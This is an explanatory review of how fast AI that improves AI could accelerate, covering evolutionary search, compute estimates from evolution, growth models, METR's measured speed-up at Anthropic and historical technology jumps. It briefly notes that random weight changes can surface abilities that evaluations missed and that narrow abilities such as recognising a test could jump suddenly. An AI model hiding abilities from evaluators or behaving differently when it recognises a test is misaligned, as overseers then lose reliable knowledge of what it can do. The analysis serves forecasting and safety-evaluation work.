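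Expert hints have a less consistent effect. ShinkaEvolve found the best known way to pack circles into a square in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which presents a simpler search method, removing the hints and starting code made no difference to circle packing but hurt results on another problem.

How returns change with compute also depends on how a search divides its compute budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks, varying the number of separate searches and the number of rounds in each. The best split changed with the strategy, the task and the total budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single search was the best with forty. A ranking at one budget is therefore a poor guide to results at a much larger one.

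Some methods keep improving with more compute after others stop. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI agents should manage the improvement of deployed models, describes a test that varied the number of revision rounds from one to twelve. The proposed method did better with every increase, while an older one soon levelled off. Using a larger model to make the revisions also helped, as AlphaEvolve's results would suggest.

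*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for AI agents that do machine-learning research. If N agents work in parallel for time t, their score out of 100 is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. As an illustration, suppose the score is 50 and both γt + 1 and βN + 1 equal 100. Reaching 75 requires g to triple. Running the same agents for longer would take about 10,000 times as much time, whereas increasing both time and agents takes about 29 times as much of each, or roughly 860 times the compute. The formula assumes from the outset that returns diminish and that scores approach 100, so a good fit is weak evidence that no other pattern is possible. It also holds the agents' underlying model fixed.

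### Searching a model's weights directly

Evolution strategies apply trial and error to a neural network's weights. Following the description in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the program makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise εᵢ to the weights θ of each, and scores them. It rescales the scores to have a mean of zero and then moves the weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

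θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ F̂ᵢεᵢ

where F̂ᵢ is copy i's rescaled score and α sets the size of the step. Like other evolutionary search, this needs only a score, such as whether an answer passes a test.

Most researchers thought this was hopeless for large models, because random noise in billions of dimensions rarely points in a useful direction. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters this way. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) then introduced EGGROLL, which builds each block of noise from two short lists of random numbers. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

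The shortcut reduces accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under a simplified model, it adds only 0.098% to the random variation in each step for blocks of that width. They also halved the number of tests needed for each direction of noise. With equal running time, their version did better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen experiments on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none. These advances reduce the compute needed for each attempt, but this is a one-off gain, and they don't show how fast returns diminish after that.

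### Could search produce general intelligence?

The searches described so far improve something that people have largely designed. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed automating the design of general AI itself. The usual approach, argues Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, is to discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then somehow combine them. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn as much as possible by itself, starting from very simple beginnings. It rests on what Clune calls three pillars:

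- **Architectures.** The algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network.
- **Learning algorithms.** It searches for the rules by which the network learns. DiscoRL, the learning rule that Google DeepMind found by search, is a later example.
- **Learning environments.** It invents the problems on which the AI trains, in an order that suits what the AI can already do.

Clune considers the last pillar the hardest and least studied. Scoring environments by how much general intelligence they produce gives no guidance early on, just as selecting bacteria by their IQ test results would fail because every bacterium scores zero. A score can also reward a series of small improvements that leads to a dead end. Microwave ovens came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would not have led to them.

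Clune's preferred answer is open-ended search. An early attempt, POET, generated obstacle courses together with simulated robots to cross them. It made new courses by slightly changing ones that a robot could already manage, and kept only those that were neither too easy nor too hard. Robots could move between courses, and one that had trained elsewhere often outperformed a robot that was stuck. But POET could only make obstacle courses, so it could never have produced a robot that plays chess.

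Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) was more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He argued that simple methods that can absorb vast amounts of compute tend to win in the end, and that evolution had already produced general intelligence. An open-ended search would also need no definition or measure of general intelligence, he argued, because people would recognise it when it appeared. In the near to middle term, however, he expected manual design to produce better systems.

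### The price of re-running evolution

Clune hoped an AI-GA would not need "a planet-sized computer", but gave no estimate of the compute it would need. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed for the most wasteful version. The report was about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. One of her reference points, the evolution anchor, is all the computation done in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons.

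In Epoch AI's summary, the average ancestor computes about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and about 10^21 such creatures are alive at any time. At 10^4 operations per second each, they perform about 10^41 operations over roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, starts instead from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. It assumes that life computes no more efficiently than a human body or brain, and gets upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, close to Cotra's figure of 10^41.

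Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly 17 orders of magnitude fewer. A run of 10^27 operations, 400 times PaLM's, would still be too small by a factor of 100 trillion. Training compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, according to figures in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. At that rate, closing the remaining gap would take another 25 years.

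Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and put most of the rest on routes that need less compute. Even so, her overall forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too slow. Astral Codex Ten attributes this mainly to algorithmic progress, which made training about 200% more efficient each year rather than the roughly 30% Cotra expected. AI development has made great progress without using anywhere near 10^41 operations.

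Such figures are very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, calculated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take a computer capable of between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. Cotra's figure is towards the low end of that total. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

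A deliberate search could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and much of its selection went into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But all these figures leave out the compute needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Simulating a physically exact world would take an impossible amount of compute, though Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a search would need one.

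### How lucky was evolution?

All these estimates assume that a second run of evolution would also produce intelligence, but it might not. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence can't show, at least in any straightforward way, how likely intelligence was to evolve. If it evolves on only one in a million planets with life, a search that copies evolution would need about a million runs, which would raise 10^41 operations to 10^47.

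Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which there are many observers like you. There are far more of them if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption all but rules out the possibility that it evolved here by extreme luck. Many people find it hard to accept that this conclusion holds almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here is uninformative, and other evidence has to settle the question.

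Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory and tool use, as crows and elephants did in their own lineages. Our existence didn't require this to happen more than once, so the repetition suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extremely hard. The first neurons, or the final step to human intelligence, may still have taken great luck.

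Timing also gives a clue to how many very unlikely steps evolution needed to produce intelligence. By analogy, a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks, some of which would normally take days, will rarely succeed. When the burglar does succeed, the hard locks each take about the same time, and about that much time is left at the end. A lot of time left therefore means there were few hard locks. The Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared. If evolution had needed seven very unlikely steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The same reasoning suggests at most one such step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

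Shulman and Bostrom concluded that evolution moderately supports the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to find, and strongly supports it under the self-indication assumption. But they doubted that anyone could reduce the compute needed to copy evolution to a practical amount.

### Starting from trained models

The evolution anchor estimates the compute needed for a search that starts from almost nothing, such as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. Today's searches start from a model that gradient descent has already trained on a vast amount of human writing. With that training done, each improvement takes roughly the compute for one attempt divided by p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A good starting point can make p enormously larger.

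In a direct test, Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) added random noise 1,000 times to the weights of trained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tested each altered model on reasoning tasks. Many of the altered models did better than the original, and the share was higher for larger models. For current models, the share is high enough that randomly guessing changes to the weights works as a post-training method.

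*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) proposes an explanation. A trained model may have an ability that it doesn't show but that a region of nearby weights would bring out. Random changes to the weights can land in that region if it is wide enough. In a test on 18 models, the search tried 300 random changes to each and kept the 20 that scored highest on school maths problems. For 12 of the models, at least one of the 20 also beat the original on new problems. On average, though, only a fifth of the 20 did, so most of them had been selected through luck.

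If that explanation is right, these searches mostly find abilities that training has already put within reach. Gan and Isola also found that a change that helps with one task tends to make the model worse at others, so the results don't show that random search can make a model better at everything. They still matter for safety evaluation, because trying a few hundred random changes takes very little compute compared with training, and somebody with access to the weights could find an ability this way that a test of the original weights missed.

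Starting from trained models also weakens the worry about luck. No observer's existence depends on language models working, so their success is evidence about how hard it is to build capable AI, without the selection effect that complicates the evidence from evolution. But this evidence covers only what the models can already do, and the remaining steps to general intelligence could still be hard.

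The evolution anchor is therefore a poor guide to how far search has to go from here. That depends more on how quickly p falls as a search uses up the improvements near its starting point, and on whether those improvements help train a better model, which would let the next search start with a higher p.

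## How fast could AI that improves AI accelerate?

A leading estimate is that software progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research. Under other plausible values for the quantities behind that estimate, progress would slow down instead. Measurements at Anthropic suggest that its models are already improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025, although people still lead most of the research.

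### The standard growth model

Most estimates start from an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software quality, which covers everything that lets a developer get more out of the same chips. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast software quality improves.

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth the same workforce can achieve. A fixed workforce therefore slows down over time, and AI companies have avoided this partly by hiring very quickly.

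Full automation changes where the labour comes from. If AI systems do all the research, a developer can run twice as many of them on the same chips whenever the software becomes twice as efficient. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × (kA)^λ = cA^(1 + λ − β), where c = k^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^(λ − β). The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is exactly 1, software keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls even though the automated workforce keeps expanding. In this model, Yudkowsky's question about the return on reinvested cognition is whether r is above 1.

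Researchers can estimate r from history. If research labour and software quality both grew steadily over some period, r is the number of times quality doubled for each doubling of labour.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so that is equivalent to the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models.

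### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues took their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which covered three areas of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The total is

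4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

| Doublings completed | Length of latest doubling | Time since full automation | Pace compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14.0 months | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 months | 16.0 months | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 17.2 months | 11.4 times |

At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and the calculation leaves out any earlier acceleration.

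The estimate of r is very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 0.73, the bottom of the interval for computer vision, each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before, and nine doublings take about eight years. If r is instead 3.21, the top of the interval for language models, progress reaches the tenfold pace in less than six months.

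The historical data could also be systematically biased. Developers were using far more compute each year while they made these software improvements, and some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), pay off mainly at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical figure. On the other hand, most estimates leave out post-training and scaffolds, where AI agents have made some of their clearest gains. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area, which could bias the result in either direction.

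Economists have mostly tested this kind of equation on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for a workforce thousands of times larger.

### How generation time limits the acceleration

Taken literally, the equation implies that software quality reaches infinity in a finite time when r is above 1. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months, which produces a vertical asymptote on a graph. Physical limits would stop the process earlier, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found a reason to doubt the asymptote even without those limits.

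The equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system helps build its successor, which can contribute only once it is ready. If each generation takes at least some minimum time to build, only a finite number can be completed by any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is also finite, even if each generation adds more than the last.

Ord proved that a vertical asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. Chalmers's speed explosion meets the first condition, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If generations took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months instead, with the nth taking 12/n, the total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. Generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly. The size of each improvement matters much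 less, because adding the same fixed amount every time would be enough if generation time kept halving.

Growth can accelerate without a vertical asymptote. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would eventually outgrow any steady exponential but remain finite on every date.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the growth equation. In terms of r = λ/β, Ord's quantity equals 1 + β(r − 1), so it is above 1 exactly when r is. With Chan and colleagues' values, both are about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1.

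Ord also makes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the speed of progress, which is hard to believe. But their conclusion doesn't depend on that value, because steady historical growth fixes only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, r is still 1.39, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. Ord's quantity falls to 1.28.

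Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, improving how developers train a model takes months, and redesigning a scaffold can take seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from people, settle at a steady, very high rate once generation time reached its minimum, and eventually level off. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

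Generation time also determines how large a jump safety evaluators would face with each new model and how long they would have before the next. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks. If building a new model still took three months, each would have to be about a hundred times better than the last by this measure to keep that pace. If generation time fell to two weeks, each model would be only twice as good as the last, but the next would arrive two weeks later.

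### Are there enough chips for the experiments?

Automated researchers would need compute to test their ideas. How much this slows them depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the research workforce grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and the existing staff already use all the chips, the newcomers achieve nothing. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times compute, it rises tenfold. If researchers can easily replace experiments with better reasoning, progress speeds up even more.

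Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate in 2025 how easily research labor can replace computing power in AI research. Their estimates range from the two being needed in fixed proportions to easy replacement, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The answer depends on how large an experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as showing that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone wouldn't solve the problem in that case. They reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training by the same factor, so the models that researchers need to learn about grow just as quickly.

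However, experiments may not have to grow like that. Researchers can already predict some features of large training runs from very small ones, and a huge automated workforce might make these predictions better. Some improvements need no training run at all. For instance, the scorer for AlphaEvolve's new matrix code only had to time it on a chip. But a training recipe that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and nobody knows how often better predictions could prevent such failures.

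The estimates of r may also obscure the effect of a chip shortage. Suppose that half of the effect credited to additional researchers (an invented figure, for illustration) came from the additional compute they used. Without more compute, λ would fall from 1.40 to 0.70 and r to about 0.69, low enough for progress to fade. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and write that more data is needed to settle the question.

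### Efficiency and capability both have to improve

The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work it does per unit of compute.

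An explosion in AI progress requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. Capability gains alone let AI take on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all, so the automated workforce never grows.

Tadepalli calculated separate returns for efficiency and capability, with 1 again as the threshold. Efficiency, the amount of AI work that a unit of compute can do on a fixed task, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. That gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli combined the growth of AI time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The returns are 3.45 after excluding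 growth that came from more compute.

Both figures have wide 95% intervals, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from the past. A more informative result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the combinations. Time horizons, the most widely quoted sign of rapid progress, count towards capability, which probably isn't the constraint. Even if they rose much faster, the efficiency returns would still be 1.07.

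The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates differ widely. Tadepalli's central figure implies that efficiency doubles about every nine months. If it doubled every 4.5 months, the rate that Chan and colleagues use, the returns would be about 2.1. Tadepalli also includes an estimate limited to improvements that work equally well at any scale. By that estimate, they made training 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which would put the returns at about 0.1. The 4.5-month and 2.6-fold figures describe training, whereas Tadepalli's model requires the efficiency of running an AI model, so neither is a direct substitute. But they show how much the answer depends on which software improvements would still have helped without more compute.

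Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, which could make an explosion look harder.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go ten times as fast. If AI did 99% of it, the project would go a hundred times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks left to people and how quickly AI takes them over.

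Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model by Davidson and others in which growth can become explosive even though some tasks lag behind, provided that automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. But nobody has good data on which tasks will lag. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's own research, that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

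Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to remain weak at open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also argue that the effects of AI depend less on its capabilities than on how quickly people and organisations change.

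AI research can avoid the problem with open-ended work more easily than most fields. Much of it is digital and has clear measures of success, so agents can make a change, see whether it helped and learn from the result. Learning this way also eases a shortage of training data, since the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace. Choosing which problem to work on is much harder to score, and in fields such as biology, feedback requires slow, expensive experiments. An explosion could therefore make AI far better at mathematics and programming than at other things.

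Slow organisations are a weaker objection to the growth model, because a developer can use a better AI system for its own research almost immediately. They could still delay AI's benefits elsewhere and the response to its risks.

### Training runs of three months

A large training run can take three months or more, and automated researchers can't shorten it just by thinking faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers can avoid this delay by continuing to improve one model through post-training instead of starting again, or reduce it by making training more efficient. If efficiency doubles, an equally capable model that took three months to train takes six weeks.

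Extra efficiency shortens a training run only if the developer doesn't use it to train a more capable model, and competition encourages developers to do that. Repeated post-training may eventually reach the limit of what the original model can support. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow an explosion. If Ord is right, long runs would at least prevent the time between model generations from shrinking towards zero.

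### What METR measured at Anthropic

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that this score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4, possibly because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR's overall estimate of a rough doubling applies only to well-specified tasks.

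METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025.

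Progress has sped up this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent acceleration is in addition to that earlier one. A new training method could in principle explain the recent acceleration too. METR had reasons for attributing it to AI instead, but Anthropic redacted them.

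Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that its progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. The company's internal models don't fit that explanation. The change was also larger than some specialists had expected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's rules set the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate of progress, plausibly because of AI, so it matters whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above 2. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure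 was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

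Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments also grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. That is like every researcher doing ten days of work each day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

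Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, but the agreement with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research's response to an earlier claim by the company, judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely, though Anthropic has better models now. Cotra's figure also depends on a simple formula for combining labour and compute. If experiments limit progress more than the formula assumes, doubling the pace would require an even larger labour speed-up.

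Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation. Statements like these don't show how much AI speeds up the work.

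Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports a larger gain on a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures are unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

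The overall pace has only about doubled, despite a 52-fold gain on one piece of code and an eightfold increase in code written. As with AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training code, a gain on one task produces a smaller overall gain when the rest of the work doesn't speed up as much.

### Does the doubling support the growth model?

METR's result is good evidence that AI labour speeds up AI research, which is half of the feedback loop. It is much weaker evidence about r, which determines whether the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was also growing over the same period, while the growth model holds compute fixed. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

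METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord's mathematics is a reason for caution about such extrapolations, because measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will keep accelerating. Near the threshold, a small error in measuring the returns can also reverse the forecast.

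The doubling does change the starting point. Chan and colleagues' 4.5 months comes from an estimate published in 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. If software were already improving twice as fast when AI took over all the research, a further tenfold increase would take about nine months instead of 17 at the same r. If r is below 1, the faster start would still bring more progress at first, but progress would then slow.

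## What does past progress say about sudden jumps?

Large jumps in technology are rare, and AI's progress since 2019 has mostly followed trends that could have been projected, though they were steep enough to surprise most forecasters. People did nearly all the research behind this progress, so the past record is a weaker guide to what happens when AI systems do the research.

### A search for jumps in other technologies

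The research group AI Impacts studied discontinuities in past technologies to learn whether AI is likely to have one (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers collected candidates, such as the cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one, they chose a measure they could track over a long period and worked out how fast it had been improving before each new record.

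The researchers measured a jump by how many years earlier the progress came than it would have at the old rate. In their example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large.

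| Case | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 years |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | None over 10 years |
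| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | None over 10 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in recognising images | None over 10 years |

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had a large one. Many of these jumps shrink if the earlier trend is drawn differently. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a trend whose growth rate was itself rising. Only ten events produced a large jump that the researchers judged a clear break with the past trend.

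Those ten events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The true share for technology in general is probably much lower, because the researchers looked where they expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about four of the 50 technologies on its list would show a large, clear jump, and even that may be too high. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts puts the default chance of a large jump quite low. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The group wasn't convinced by the arguments that AGI would be different, but it didn't rule them out.

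### Which measures jumped?

The large jumps had no single cause. Nuclear weapons drew on a new source of energy, the 1987 superconductor was a new material, and the *Great Eastern* was just a much bigger ship. Jumps of more than ten years appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of the six trends that came closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin. Neither of those two was large. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were a huge jump in energy per weight but not clearly one in cost-effectiveness.

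Six trends are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. Many people work on what makes a product valuable, so improvements come steadily, whereas a single feature can improve suddenly once somebody finds a reason to pursue it. AI developers compete hard on general usefulness, but safety evaluators often look for narrower abilities, such as breaking into a hardened network or recognising a test. Those abilities could jump even if general usefulness improves smoothly.

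Some inventions and discoveries also sped up later progress in their field. Book output in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A forecast that included the jump but kept the old growth rate would have been further off each year.

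### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the best-known argument for smooth progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version of most things is easier to make and many teams are trying. The worse system would be valuable enough to change the world before the better one arrived. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it.

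Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but he still expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated this with Christiano in writing in 2021, thinks that small improvements in a system can abruptly change what it can do. One of his comparisons is with a nuclear reactor. In an example with invented numbers, if each neutron in a chain reaction produces 0.99 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 40 after a thousand rounds. If each produces 1.01, the million grow to 21 billion. The slightly worse reactor comes first, but it gives little idea of what the better one will do. The growth model has a similar threshold at r = 1.

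Yudkowsky also doubted that people reliably build a slightly worse version of a technology before the better one. Researchers can overlook a good idea for years and then get most of its benefit at once. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep early AI from having much effect on the economy, so economic growth might give no warning. Christiano replied that large overlooked gains are more common in small fields and become rarer as a field gains people and money.

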